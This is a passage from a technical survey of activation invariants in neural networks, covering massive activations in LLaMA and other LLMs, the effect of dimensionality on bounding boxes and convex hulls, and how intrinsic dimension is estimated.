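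In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations occur at only two of the hidden vector's 4,096 coordinates, 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. A text has four of them if it contains a full stop or line break, and two otherwise. They appear at layer 2 and barely change until layer 30 of 32.

Sun and colleagues measured massive activations on 100 long texts. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest averaged 2,556.8, with a standard deviation of 141, and the next averaged −1,507, with a standard deviation of 83. An activation of median size in the same model averaged 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3. In LLaMA2-13B, the standard deviations of the massive activations were only about 1% of their averages.

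These values vary little relative to their size, but their standard deviation of 141 is far larger than an ordinary activation, so Daikon's template x = a would fail. A narrow range would fit only with a condition on the token's position, because the same coordinate is small at most other tokens.

This variation might not matter, partly because RMSNorm rescales the activations before the next layer receives them. If we use the averages above and ignore the other coordinates, the root mean square of the vector is about 46, so RMSNorm turns the two massive activations into 55.1 and −32.5. If both grow by 5%, the root mean square also grows by 5%, and the normalised values don't change. The next layer's input is therefore much closer to constant than the recorded activations are.

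To test whether the model depends on these values, Sun and colleagues changed them during a run and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Setting the four massive activations of LLaMA2-7B to zero made perplexity infinite and reduced average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests from 69% to 37%. Setting four activations of median size to zero had no such effect. When they replaced the massive activations with their averages, perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed at 5.47. They concluded that the model uses massive activations as biases, which are constants that it adds regardless of the input.

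Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on many more models. They also put the special start token that most models expect before each text, which Sun and colleagues had left out of their main tests. These are some of their perplexities on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Unchanged | Massive activations set to zero | Set to their average |
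|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

The earlier claim that massive activations are crucial therefore holds for only some models, and Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which. The table is also weaker evidence that these activations are constant than it seems. In LLaMA-2-7B, replacing them with their average does no harm, which is good evidence of constancy because the model clearly depends on them. In OPT-6.7B, setting them to zero also does no harm, so the test would give the same result even if the average described the values poorly.

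In Falcon-7B and two of the Gemma-3 models, massive activations also occurred at tokens with ordinary meanings, such as "polished" and "cold". In several Gemma models, they grew from layer to layer instead of staying level. Gemma-7B and the Gemma-2 models had them only when the text began with the start token. Owen and colleagues did confirm that massive activations are few and occur at a few fixed coordinates.

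A model can also perform almost as well without these near-constant values. When Owen and colleagues trained a LLaMA model with about a billion parameters, its largest activation was 1,416. Replacing the normalisation layers with a different function reduced this to 47, while average accuracy on a set of tasks fell only from 50.3% to 49.9%. The near-constant values are therefore properties of particular trained models, and a new version of a model may not have them.

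### The layer and the channel where they arise

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces massive activations to one layer in each model studied. In Qwen3-4B, this is layer 7, where RMSNorm enlarges the first token's vector much more than other tokens' vectors. The feed-forward block, a small network that processes each token separately, then amplifies it further. The result mostly persists through later layers because each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it.

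Shi and colleagues also compared the first token's hidden vector across inputs from different tasks. After layer 7, its direction was nearly the same for all inputs. A fixed start token can't explain this similarity, because Qwen3-4B has no special start token and the first token was an ordinary word that differed between inputs.

But a vector with massive activations has a stable direction almost automatically. If two vectors share LLaMA2-7B's average massive activations, and their remaining coordinates are completely unrelated with a combined length of 100 in each vector, their cosine similarity is still 0.999, where 1 means identical directions. The stable direction therefore implies little beyond the fact that one or two coordinates are nearly constant, and thousands of others could vary freely.

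Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, looked for what triggers massive activations. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, these arise in the feed-forward block of the second layer. In their example, coordinate 894 of the block's input was 8.8 at the first token, and every other coordinate was below 2 in absolute value. At the other four tokens, coordinate 894 was between −0.8 and 1.1.

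The block's formula explains how 8.8 can lead to activations of about 400. It computes two linear functions of its input, passes one through SiLU (a smooth relative of ReLU) and multiplies the results. If one input coordinate x is very large, both factors grow in proportion to x, so the output grows with its square:

$$y \approx x^2 \sum_j \alpha_j\, \omega_j$$

The vectors ωⱼ are the columns of the block's last weight matrix, rescaled to length 1, and the weights determine the coefficients αⱼ. For coordinate 894, one coefficient accounts for 99.98% of the coefficients' sum of squares. Like a massive activation, the corresponding column has most of its magnitude in a few coordinates.

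Mao and colleagues tested this by feeding the block random vectors. Massive activations appeared when they moved the largest value to coordinate 894, but not when they moved it to coordinate 0 or 1742. They found a similar coordinate in five other models, although in three of them the trigger was a strongly negative value.

This gives an implication between a moderate activation and an enormous one, which is a more informative invariant than a constant. There is good evidence that one coordinate is sufficient, but that coordinate may not be necessary. Mao and colleagues also overwrote coordinate 894 at the first token of ten sentences and measured how much attention later went to that token. The share stayed near 89% for every value down to −2.5, including values that are ordinary for other tokens, and fell to about 46% only when the value was below −7.5. Other coordinates must therefore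 contribute to the effect on attention. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that some models may need an account involving several coordinates, and they don't explain why training selects a particular one.

### Neurons that were always zero

In ReLU networks, the template x = a also fits, with a = 0, any neuron that was off in every run. Such a neuron may be off on every possible input, and this can sometimes be proved from the weights. Suppose the inputs are pixels between 0 and 1 and the neuron computes ReLU(0.5x₁ − x₂ − 0.6). The expression inside the ReLU is largest at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where it is −0.1, so the neuron never turns on. With a bias of −0.4, it would turn on for some inputs, such as x₂ = 0 and any x₁ above 0.8. If none of the recorded images turned it on, the two neurons would have identical records.

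These neurons tend to stay off during training. ReLU is flat below zero, so an example that leaves a neuron off produces no gradient for its incoming weights. If every training example leaves it off, those weights change only through something else, such as a penalty on large weights. The neuron may also turn on again if earlier layers change its inputs.

Neurons that always output zero produce many trivial relations. A hundred of them give 4,950 pairwise equalities, and each is less than or equal to every other ReLU neuron in the network. It makes sense to list these neurons once and remove them before looking for other relations. With a smooth activation function such as SiLU, exact zeros are rare, so the user has to choose how close to zero an activation must stay for the neuron to count as off.

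### Approximate linear relations

Most linear relations among neurons hold only approximately. Least squares is the usual way to find one. It approximates one neuron's activation by a linear combination of some of the others, using the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared errors over the recorded runs. The error left in each run is the residual.

In the small network from earlier, no linear formula fits N21 exactly in all five runs. Least squares without a constant gives N21 ≈ 0.48 N11 − 0.07 N12, which accounts for 97% of the variance of N21. The largest residual is 0.11, at the input (1, 0), so a likely invariant is that N21 stays within 0.11 of the formula. This invariant bounds a combination of neurons, as an octagon does, but with fitted coefficients. It fails at (3, 0), where the formula gives 1.23 and N21 is 0.9. That error of 0.33 is three times the largest in the recorded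 runs.

A small residual means little by itself, because a neuron that hardly varies is close to its own average in every run. One should measure the residual on inputs that weren't used for the fit and compare it with how much the neuron varies. The largest residual matters more than the average, because an invariant has to hold on every input.

Principal component analysis (PCA) can find relations among all the coordinates together. It subtracts the average vector and finds the direction in which the recorded vectors vary most, called the first principal component. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. If the vectors hardly vary along some direction v, then v · h is nearly the same in every run, which is an approximate linear relation. The last components therefore give these relations, though published summaries usually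 report how much variance the first ones explain.

Chau, Křetínský and Mohr (2023), in *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks*, use least squares to make networks smaller. In each layer, they keep some neurons as a basis and approximate each of the others by a linear combination of the basis neurons. To remove a neuron, they multiply its outgoing weights by each basis neuron's coefficient and add the result to that basis neuron's outgoing weights. For example, if a neuron's activation is always half that of a basis neuron and its outgoing weights are (1, 2), then the basis neuron's outgoing weights change from (−1, 3) to (−0.5, 4), and the next layer receives the same sums as before.

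If the linear relation is exact on a set of inputs, the smaller network gives the same outputs on that set. The simplest case is a neuron that is always zero, where every coefficient is zero. Chau and colleagues write that exact equality "virtually never holds" in real networks, so the interesting results concern approximate relations.

Chau and colleagues removed about 60% of the neurons from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks with three hidden layers of 100 neurons before test accuracy changed much. From MNIST networks with four layers of at least 400 neurons, they could remove 80% without a significant loss of accuracy, compared with 55% for a method that merges neurons with similar incoming weights. Letting several remaining neurons stand in for a removed one also worked better than an earlier method that keeps a single representative from each group of similar neurons. On CIFAR-10, accuracy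 didn't stay level in the same way.

These results show a lot of redundancy, but accuracy is a weak test of a linear relation. A classifier's answer changes only if a different class gets the highest score, so individual activations can be quite inaccurate without affecting it. Chau and colleagues therefore also removed 30% of an MNIST network and measured each removed neuron's error on new images, divided by its largest error on the images used for the fit. The geometric mean of these ratios over 100 images was very small, but a few near-zero errors can lower a geometric mean sharply. For some neurons the largest ratio was above one, so a bound on the residual taken from the images used for the fit would have been false.

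They also proved a bound on how far the smaller network's output can differ from the original:

$$\lVert \tilde N(x) - N(x) \rVert \le b\,\frac{1 - a^{L-1}}{1 - a}$$

L is the number of layers, b grows with the largest replacement error, and a depends on the size of the weights. If a is 3 and L is 6, the bound is 121 times b. Chau and colleagues call the bound not yet very practical, and the actual errors were far smaller. The bound applies only to inputs on which the replacement errors stay below the assumed limit. Recorded runs can't guarantee that they will for new inputs.

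### How scale misleads

PCA gives more weight to coordinates with larger variance, so massive activations can dominate it. Suppose a hidden vector has 4,095 ordinary, uncorrelated coordinates, each with a variance of 0.25, and one coordinate that is 2,557 at the first token and zero everywhere else. If one recorded token in 100 is a first token, that coordinate has a variance of about 64,700, while the variances of the others add up to about 1,000. The leading component then accounts for 98% of the total variance, and reaching 99% takes nearly 1,500 more components.

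The leading component gives no information about the other 4,095 coordinates, even though the vectors in this example look almost one-dimensional. Its share also depends on which tokens are in the data. If only one token in 4,096 is a first token, the share falls to about 61%, although the model is the same.

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, observed this pattern in real models. They counted how many components are needed to explain a given share of the variance in each layer. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, very few components accounted for even 90% or 95% of the variance, and the number rose again in the last layers. In BERT, Gemma, Llama and OLMo-2, the number changed gradually. The sharp drop coincided with unusually large coordinates. Activations reached about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in an 8-billion-parameter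 Llama model.

The models may differ partly because Li and Subramani recorded activations only at words. Llama and Gemma models normally receive a start token before the text, and the largest activations tend to be at that token, so recording only words would miss them. Qwen has no start token, so its largest activations would be at the first word instead.

Li and Subramani also trained simple classifiers to predict grammatical features, such as whether a verb was in the past tense, from the hidden vectors. In English, the classifiers were right at least about 90% of the time at every layer, even those that seemed to have only a few dimensions. The variance that PCA would have discarded evidently contained grammatical information.

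Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation before PCA prevents one coordinate from dominating, but it also magnifies coordinates that are mostly noise. Another option is to describe the massive coordinates separately and analyse the rest. Either way, a claim that a layer has few dimensions means little unless the scaling and the choice of tokens are reported.

### Low rank and shared subspaces

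Golowich and colleagues found low-rank structure in language models' outputs rather than in their activations. They built large tables of logits, with a row for each beginning of a text and a column for each pair of a continuation and a possible next token. The tables were approximately low-rank, meaning that each row was close to a weighted sum of a few shared rows. This structure was absent at the start of training, so the architecture doesn't force it.

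Golowich and colleagues used the low rank of the logits to generate a continuation of one prompt by combining the model's outputs on unrelated or even nonsensical prompts. But these linear relations hold between outputs on different prompts. Low rank in the logits doesn't imply that any neuron is a linear combination of others, because two hidden vectors can differ in many directions that don't affect the logits.

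In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) trained three small transformers from different random starting weights to predict a sequence that moves randomly among four states. Each had 64 hidden coordinates. In each model, he looked for directions along which the activations vary and which also affect the output, and found a three-dimensional subspace that was enough for the task. Accuracy stayed the same when he kept only the part of the hidden vector in that subspace, and fell to chance when he removed it.

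The three subspaces were at angles of 75° to 90° to one another. But their contents matched after a linear change of coordinates, with average correlations of about 0.99. A relation between particular neurons in one model would therefore be little evidence about neurons with the same numbers in another, even though all three models had learned the same thing.

Saying that a subspace is enough for the task is also a weaker claim than saying that a linear relation holds, because the hidden vectors may vary a great deal in the other 61 dimensions as long as the variation doesn't affect the answer. The task doesn't fix the size of the subspace either. In transformers that Schiffman trained on modular addition (adding numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock), the subspace grew from about 15 to 50 dimensions when he continued training with a penalty on large weights.

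### Which coordinates to use

Schiffman argues that researchers who study the details of a single network may be describing accidents of one training run. On this view, invariants should describe directions learned from the activations, because a relation that is simple along such a direction can be invisible when neurons are examined one at a time. If a weighted sum of 4,096 coordinates is constant and every weight matters, no template with two or three variables will find it, but the template x = a will find it after a rotation that makes the sum a coordinate.

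Whether a hidden vector between layers has a massive coordinate depends on the basis in which the network is written. If we merge each RMSNorm gain in a transformer into the weight matrix that follows it, we can rotate all the hidden vectors and adjust the weight matrices to compensate. Rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so RMSNorm works as before and the outputs stay the same. But the rotation could turn a massive activation of 2,557 at one coordinate into values of about 40 at each of 4,096 coordinates.

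Trained models consistently put their largest activations on one or two coordinates, even though nothing requires this. A search that ignored individual coordinates might therefore describe these activations in a much more complicated way than necessary.

The argument for rotation fails inside a feed-forward layer with ReLU, because ReLU acts on each sum separately and rotating the sums first changes the result. The only changes to the neurons that preserve what the network computes are reordering and rescaling by positive factors. On/off patterns and always-zero outputs are properties of individual neurons and have no meaning along arbitrary directions.

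The best coordinates therefore depend on where in the network one looks, but learned directions carry an extra risk of overfitting. A direction in a vector of 4,096 coordinates has thousands of adjustable numbers, so a search can find a weighted sum that is nearly constant over any small set of runs. Changing the activations along the direction is a stronger test than fitting it. In six language models, Schiffman found one direction that distinguishes singular from plural subjects. When he reversed the hidden vectors along it, the models assigned a higher probability to the wrong verb form than to the correct one.

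## What the number of dimensions does to inferred invariants

The small network has two neurons per layer, so five runs plotted on graph paper show fairly well where its activations lie. A layer of a language model can have 4,096 coordinates, and no realistic number of runs can fill that space. This shortage of runs affects each template differently. Boxes start to reject normal inputs, spurious linear equalities appear, and regions tighter than a box reject nearly everything.

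### How often a new run leaves the box

Suppose we record a neuron's value on n independent runs, and the values are continuous, so ties never occur. The value on a new run from the same source is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 values, so it is the largest with probability 1/(n + 1) and the smallest with the same probability. It therefore falls outside the recorded range with probability 2/(n + 1), whatever the distribution of the neuron's values.

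With d neurons, the chance that at least one leaves its range can't exceed the sum of the separate chances:

$$P(\text{outside the box}) \le \frac{2d}{n+1}$$

This limit holds however the neurons depend on one another. If they are independent, each stays within its range with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1), and multiplying these gives

$$P(\text{outside the box}) = 1 - \left(\frac{n-1}{n+1}\right)^d$$

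| Neurons | Runs | Independent neurons | Limit for any dependence | All neurons rise and fall together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60,000 | 0.13% | 0.13% | 0.003% |
| 4,096 | 60,000 | 12.8% | 13.7% | 0.003% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 99.97% | 100% | 0.2% |

These are averages over all possible recordings, and the result for a particular recording can be better or worse. ReLU roughly halves the risk, because if a neuron was off in at least one run, its lower bound is zero and only its upper bound can fail.

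The formula helps explain why Henzinger and colleagues had trouble with traffic signs. For a layer of 40 neurons, it limits the rejection of normal images to 1.3% when a class has 6,000 images, but only to 8% when a class has 1,000.

When neurons are correlated, more new runs stay within every range, because violations tend to occur in the same runs. On average, a new run violates 2d/(n + 1) ranges whether or not the neurons are related, which is 8.2 ranges for 4,096 neurons and 1,000 runs. If the neurons are independent, almost every new run violates a few ranges. If they all rise and fall with one quantity, such as the brightness of an image, about one new run in 500 violates all the ranges and the rest violate none.

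Real layers are in between. The boxes that Tang and colleagues built from 50 examples contained 1.2% of new examples, the share the formula gives for about 110 independent neurons. With 1,000 independent neurons, the boxes would have contained almost none of them. The correlations therefore helped a great deal, but not enough to make those boxes usable.

### Linear equalities without a cause

More neurons make a box too strict, but they make linear equalities too easy to satisfy. Two points always lie on a line and three on a plane. In general, n runs lie in a flat (a line, a plane or its higher-dimensional counterpart) of dimension at most n − 1. If the layer has d neurons and d is at least n, then at least

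$$d - (n - 1) = d - n + 1$$

independent linear equalities hold exactly in every run, where "independent" means that none follows from the others. For 1,000 runs and 4,096 neurons, this gives 3,097 equalities, even if the neurons have nothing to do with each other.

The relation N21 = 0.3 N11 − 0.2 N12 + 0.2 failed on the fourth run of the small network. It was an accident of this kind, because any three runs of three variables satisfy at least 3 − 3 + 1 = 1 linear equality.

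Similarly, if someone writes down the 3,097 equalities as a list, a single new run will normally break every one. The new total is still 3,096, because suitable combinations of the broken equalities also fit the new run. A program that refits after each run could therefore keep reporting thousands of exact equalities for a long time, none of which would predict the next run. Any true equality, such as the zero sum that LayerNorm forces, would be hidden among them.

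There are two ways to avoid accidental equalities. One is to record more than d runs. When d is 4,096, an exact linear equality among continuous activations that holds over 4,097 or more runs almost certainly has a cause. The other is to limit the number of neurons in each equality, as Daikon does. An equality among three neurons can fit only three runs by accident, so a fourth run tests it.

Approximate equalities that arise by chance persist over more runs than exact ones. Suppose 4,096 independent neurons each have a variance of 1. Any weighted sum of them whose squared weights add up to 1 then also has a variance of 1. However, a standard result on random matrices implies that with 8,192 runs, some such sum will appear to have a variance of only about 0.09. With 60,000 runs, the lowest apparent variance is still about 0.55. The last component in principal component analysis is the sum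 with the lowest apparent variance, so a small variance there is weak evidence of a relation unless the number of runs is many times the number of neurons.

### The number of candidates

A layer of 4,096 neurons has 8,192 upper and lower bounds, 8,386,560 pairs of neurons and about 11.4 billion triples. Some candidate invariants about pairs and triples will survive by chance. Their number depends mainly on how often the activations of unrelated neurons violate such candidates.

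A false equality between two neurons is unlikely to be inferred, since one run normally refutes it. False orderings such as "N1 never exceeds N2" are also refuted quickly. If two unrelated neurons have the same distribution, each run contradicts the ordering with probability one half. At that rate, about 16 of the 16.8 million possible orderings survive 20 runs by chance, and probably none survives 30.

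A false claim that two neurons are never both on is much harder to rule out. If two independent neurons are each on in 10% of runs, both are on in only 1% of runs. The probability that none of 1,000 runs contradicts the claim is then 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.004%, which still leaves about 360 false claims among all the pairs. If each neuron is on in 5% of runs, about 686,000 false claims remain. Layers with rarely active neurons therefore need far more runs, or a correction for the number of candidates.

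### The convex hull

A box ignores how neurons vary together. The convex hull goes to the other extreme. It is the smallest convex region that contains all the recorded vectors, and it consists of their weighted averages:

$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i h_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i = 1$$

Listing the faces of a convex hull is impractical in high dimensions, but it is still practical to check whether a single vector lies inside the hull. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020) do this in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* with a linear program that searches for weights expressing the vector as a weighted average of the points that define the hull. If no such weights exist, the vector is outside.

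The hull is also the set of vectors that satisfy every linear inequality that holds in all the runs. A box uses only inequalities on single neurons, and an octagon adds inequalities on the sum or difference of two neurons. The hull uses all linear inequalities, so it is the strongest likely invariant they can express. For class 1 in the small network, the hull is the triangle with corners (1, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 0). It includes (1.5, 0) and excludes the empty corner (2, 1), as we want.

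In high dimensions, the hull is far too strict. If there are no more runs than neurons, the hull lies in a hyperplane and has no volume. Barbiero and colleagues point out that a new vector will therefore almost never be inside it. Recording somewhat more runs than neurons doesn't solve the problem.

To see why, suppose that the d neurons are independent and that each follows a standard normal distribution. A new vector h can be in the hull only if some recorded vector reaches at least as far as h in h's own direction. Otherwise, a flat boundary at right angles to that direction separates h from all the runs. Along that direction, each recorded vector has a standard normal coordinate, which exceeds the length of h with probability at most ½ exp(−‖h‖²/2). Averaging this over h and adding up the n runs gives

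$$P(\text{inside the hull}) \le \frac{n}{2} \cdot 2^{-d/2}$$

Every two additional neurons halve this limit, so the number of runs has to double to compensate. The limit falls because h gets longer with each neuron, since its squared length is a sum of d squares, while the recorded vectors extend no further along any one direction.

For 40 neurons and 60,000 runs, the limit is 2.9%, so the hull would reject at least 97% of normal inputs. A box built from the same runs would reject 0.13%.

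### Tests on images and learned embeddings

In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) tested whether real data avoid this problem. They call a prediction interpolation if the input is inside the hull of the training data and extrapolation if it is outside. Many researchers had assumed that networks work well because they interpolate.

In pixel space, the share of test patches inside the hull of the training patches fell roughly exponentially with the number of pixels, for patches cut from the centres of MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet images. The share was negligible well before the patches reached the size of whole images. Shrinking whole images to a few pixels, instead of cutting out patches, led to the same conclusion.

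One might expect a trained network to arrange its inputs more conveniently. Balestriero and colleagues therefore took 512-dimensional vectors from ResNet18, an image classifier, and randomly selected 10, 20 or 30 coordinates. These are the shares of test images inside the hull:

| Images | Source of the vectors | 10 coordinates | 20 coordinates | 30 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Trained ResNet18 | 95% | 52% | 14% |
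| MNIST | Untrained ResNet18 | 94% | 21% | 0% |
| CIFAR | Trained ResNet18 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| CIFAR | Untrained ResNet18 | 88% | 23% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Trained ResNet18 | 90% | 26% | 1% |
| ImageNet | Untrained ResNet18 | 91% | 30% | 3% |

Training made a clear difference only for MNIST, where the results also varied a lot between selections of coordinates. ImageNet's million training images, 20 times as many as the other datasets had, hardly helped either. Adding the remaining 482 coordinates can only increase the number of vectors outside the hull, because a vector that is outside on some coordinates is also outside on all of them. A box on the same 30 coordinates, built from CIFAR's 50,000 training images, would reject at most about 0.12% of new images from the same source.

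Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, used complete layers of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Every test image was outside the convex hull of the training set, both in a layer with 4,096 coordinates and in the 64-coordinate layer just before the output.

He also measured how far outside the hull the test images were. In pixel space, the farthest was about 3,500 units from the hull, whose greatest width is 13,621. Two training images were 4,838 units apart on average. The test images were moderately far out, but much closer than random points. This suggests that measuring distance from the hull would make a better monitor than testing whether a point is inside it, although the user would then have to choose a permitted distance, as with the margin around a box.

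Balestriero and colleagues conclude that an input's being outside the hull doesn't indicate that a network will fail on it, since the inputs that successful classifiers handle are nearly always outside. Barbiero and colleagues, who studied 109 datasets, found it useful to distinguish predictions inside the hull from those outside. Some of their datasets had as few as two features, and a hull can be informative with so few. Balestriero and colleagues' conclusion holds for a layer with hundreds of neurons, because a test that nearly every normal input fails can't identify the abnormal ones.

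### Theoretical estimates of the number of runs

The number of runs a hull needs depends on the shape of the region the activations fill. For points spread evenly through a cube, *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz, 2020) cites a threshold of about 2.14ᵈ points from earlier work. In high dimensions, the hull covers almost none of the cube below this threshold and almost all of it above. As a rough guide, the threshold is 2,000 points in 10 dimensions, 4 million in 20 and 16 trillion in 40. For 4,096 dimensions, the number has more than 1,350 digits.

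A ball needs even more points, because most of its volume is close to its curved surface. Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi (2019), in *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes*, show that the hull covers a share e⁻ˣ of the ball when the number of points is about

$$n = \left(\frac{d}{2x}\right)^{d/2}$$

For half the ball, x is 0.69, and in 40 dimensions the formula gives about 10²⁹ points. Balestriero and colleagues quote a much lower threshold for the ball, 2^(d/2)/d, which is about 26,000 points in 40 dimensions. This can't be right if Bonnet and colleagues' theorem holds. The lower figure appears to be the number of points one can draw before any of them falls inside the hull of the others. The mistake doesn't weaken the argument, since the correct number is far larger.

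*On the Expected Number of Facets for the Convex Hull of Samples* (Zhao, Tong and Huang, 2024) extends the theory to other distributions that look the same in every direction, and calculates how many points are enough for the hull to contain nearly every new one. If extreme values are common, a number exponential in the dimension d is enough, because a few distant points extend the hull around the ordinary ones. For normal distributions, the calculated number grows faster than any exponential cᵈ, and for an evenly filled ball it grows faster still. These numbers are sufficient but not always necessary. For the ball, the paper's number grows like exp(c d² log d) for some constant c, but Bonnet and colleagues show that slightly more than exp(½ d log d) is enough.

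### Between the box and the hull

The box accepts new runs so easily because it constrains very little. Dividing each of 40 ranges at its midpoint splits the box into 2⁴⁰ cells, or about 1.1 trillion. Sixty thousand runs can occupy at most 60,000 of them, so more than 99.9999% of the cells contain no recorded run, yet the box allows activations in every cell.

The box should accept empty cells if the neurons are independent, because nearly every normal input then produces a combination that nobody has recorded. If the neurons are strongly related, most of the empty cells may be impossible for normal inputs, and accepting them is a weakness. Checking which cells the runs left empty can't distinguish these cases, because almost all cells would be empty in both.

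A compromise between the box and the convex hull is to fix a list of m directions in advance and record the range of the activations along each. The argument for neurons applies to any such direction, so after n runs the chance of rejecting a new one is at most 2m/(n + 1). With d neurons, a box uses d directions and an octagon uses d², so for 40 neurons and 60,000 runs the limit is 0.13% for the box and 5.3% for the octagon. The hull constrains every direction, so this formula gives no useful limit for it.

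An octagon over 4,096 neurons has 16.8 million directions, which puts the upper limit on the rate far above 100%. The true rate may be much lower because many of these directions overlap, but one would have to measure it.

### How many dimensions the activations occupy

A layer with 4,096 neurons doesn't produce 4,096 independent values, and its activations may lie on or near a curved surface of much lower dimension. The surface's dimension is called the intrinsic dimension, and researchers usually estimate it from the distances between neighbouring activation vectors.

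*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* gives the formula for a common estimator, TwoNN. For each of n vectors, it divides the distance to the second-nearest neighbour by the distance to the nearest. If the ratios are μᵢ, the estimate is

$$\hat k = \frac{n}{\sum_i \log \mu_i}$$

In many dimensions, volume grows so quickly with distance that a point's second-nearest neighbour is barely farther away than its nearest. The ratios of their distances are then close to 1, and the estimated dimension is high. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026), the estimates for six language models rose from a moderate value at the start to a peak in the middle layers.

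Some estimates of intrinsic dimension are very low. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models*, recorded the last token's hidden vector at each step while a model answered a prompt. In many cases, the intrinsic dimension of these paths fell below ten in the later layers. But the dimension rose as they added more types of question, and the vectors that represent the vocabulary had an intrinsic dimension close to the full width of the model. A monitor has to accept many kinds of input, so the dimension of a few paths is a poor guide to the activations it will receive.

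The choice of words can reverse a comparison of dimension between parts of speech. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, estimated the dimension of 10,000 hidden vectors from Qwen3-8B, each with 4,096 coordinates. Nouns seemed to occupy more dimensions than prepositions in a sample with over 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When the researchers used 25 words of each kind, with 400 examples per word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

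Osman and colleagues explain this by the fact that vectors for the same word form clusters. If an estimator uses k neighbours and there are more than k examples of each word, the neighbours can all come from one cluster, and the estimate measures how a word varies with its context. If there are fewer, some neighbours must be other words, and the estimate measures the variety of the vocabulary. With 10,000 vectors and k = 128, the change should begin at about 78 different words. They found it where they predicted at every scale they tried. Neither estimate is wrong, so the dimension of the layer has no single value.

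Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, object more fundamentally that the common estimators don't track the true intrinsic dimension. They show that these estimators greatly underestimate high dimensions. They also prove that the true dimension can't increase from one layer to the next in most networks, because each layer can stretch distances only by a limited factor. Yet the estimates increase in the early layers of Llama, Mistral and Pythia models. Strictly, the intrinsic dimension for a language model is zero, since finite texts give only separate points.

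The proof is convincing, but it concerns distances that shrink towards zero, and no monitor works at that scale. A ribbon a kilometre long and a millimetre wide has two dimensions, but widely spaced points on it look like points on a line. If a layer stretches the width to a kilometre, the estimate rises from one to two, although the true dimension has not changed. The number of runs needed in practice does increase, however. Schulte and Rügamer themselves found that the estimates closely follow how widely the variance is spread over different directions, which is useful to know even if "intrinsic dimension" is the wrong name for it.

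The participation ratio measures that spread directly. If λᵢ are the variances along the principal components, it is

$$\gamma = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

which equals D when D components have equal variance and the rest have none. A massive activation can ruin it. In the earlier example of one huge coordinate and 4,095 ordinary ones, the participation ratio is 1.03.

Too few runs also make it too low. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, found that with P runs and Q neurons, the usual estimate approximately satisfies

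$$\frac{1}{\gamma_{\text{estimated}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

If the true dimension is 200 and there are 4,096 neurons, 48 runs give an estimate of about 38, and 483 runs give about 137. Chun and colleagues saw the same effect in a Llama 3 model, using 483 sentences per language, and they offer a corrected estimator. Without such a correction, a low estimate may only reflect a small number of runs.

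### What a low dimension helps with

Even when the intrinsic dimension really is low, the hull can need very many points to contain new data. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with points on a one-dimensional curve that winds through all the dimensions of the space. The number of points needed still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions. When they confined the points to a four-dimensional flat, adding more dimensions around it made no difference. The number of points needed depends on the dimension of the smallest flat that contains the data, which also determines how many linear equalities truly hold.

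New runs can also fall outside a box when the activations lie on a curve. If each neuron peaks at a different place on the curve, a new run near any peak may exceed that neuron's recorded maximum, so the chance of a violation grows with the number of neurons. But the violations will be tiny, because recorded runs are close together on a curve, and widening the box by a small margin would prevent most of them.

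This benefit shrinks quickly as the number of dimensions rises. If 60,000 runs evenly fill a two-dimensional region, the nearest recorded run is usually less than half a percent of the region's width away. In ten dimensions, it is about a third of the width away. A region with fewer than ten dimensions can therefore still be mostly empty.

### Reducing the dimension first

If the activations are close to a flat, one can find it with principal component analysis and infer invariants about the first k components. A box around 40 components has the same low rejection rate as a box around 40 neurons. Judging by the results for ResNet18, a hull becomes practical only at about ten dimensions, although those results are for randomly selected coordinates rather than principal components.

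Other ways of reducing the dimension lose more information. Balestriero and colleagues applied eight popular methods, including t-SNE, to the corners of a high-dimensional cube. Every corner is outside the hull of the others, but many appeared inside it in the two-dimensional pictures. Such a picture can't show whether a new input resembles the recorded ones.

Random projections can preserve distances, but they need many dimensions to guarantee it. By the bound that Balestriero and colleagues cite, preserving all distances among 60,000 vectors to within 30% takes about 1,200 dimensions. Preserving them to within 10% takes about 9,400, which is more than the layer originally had.

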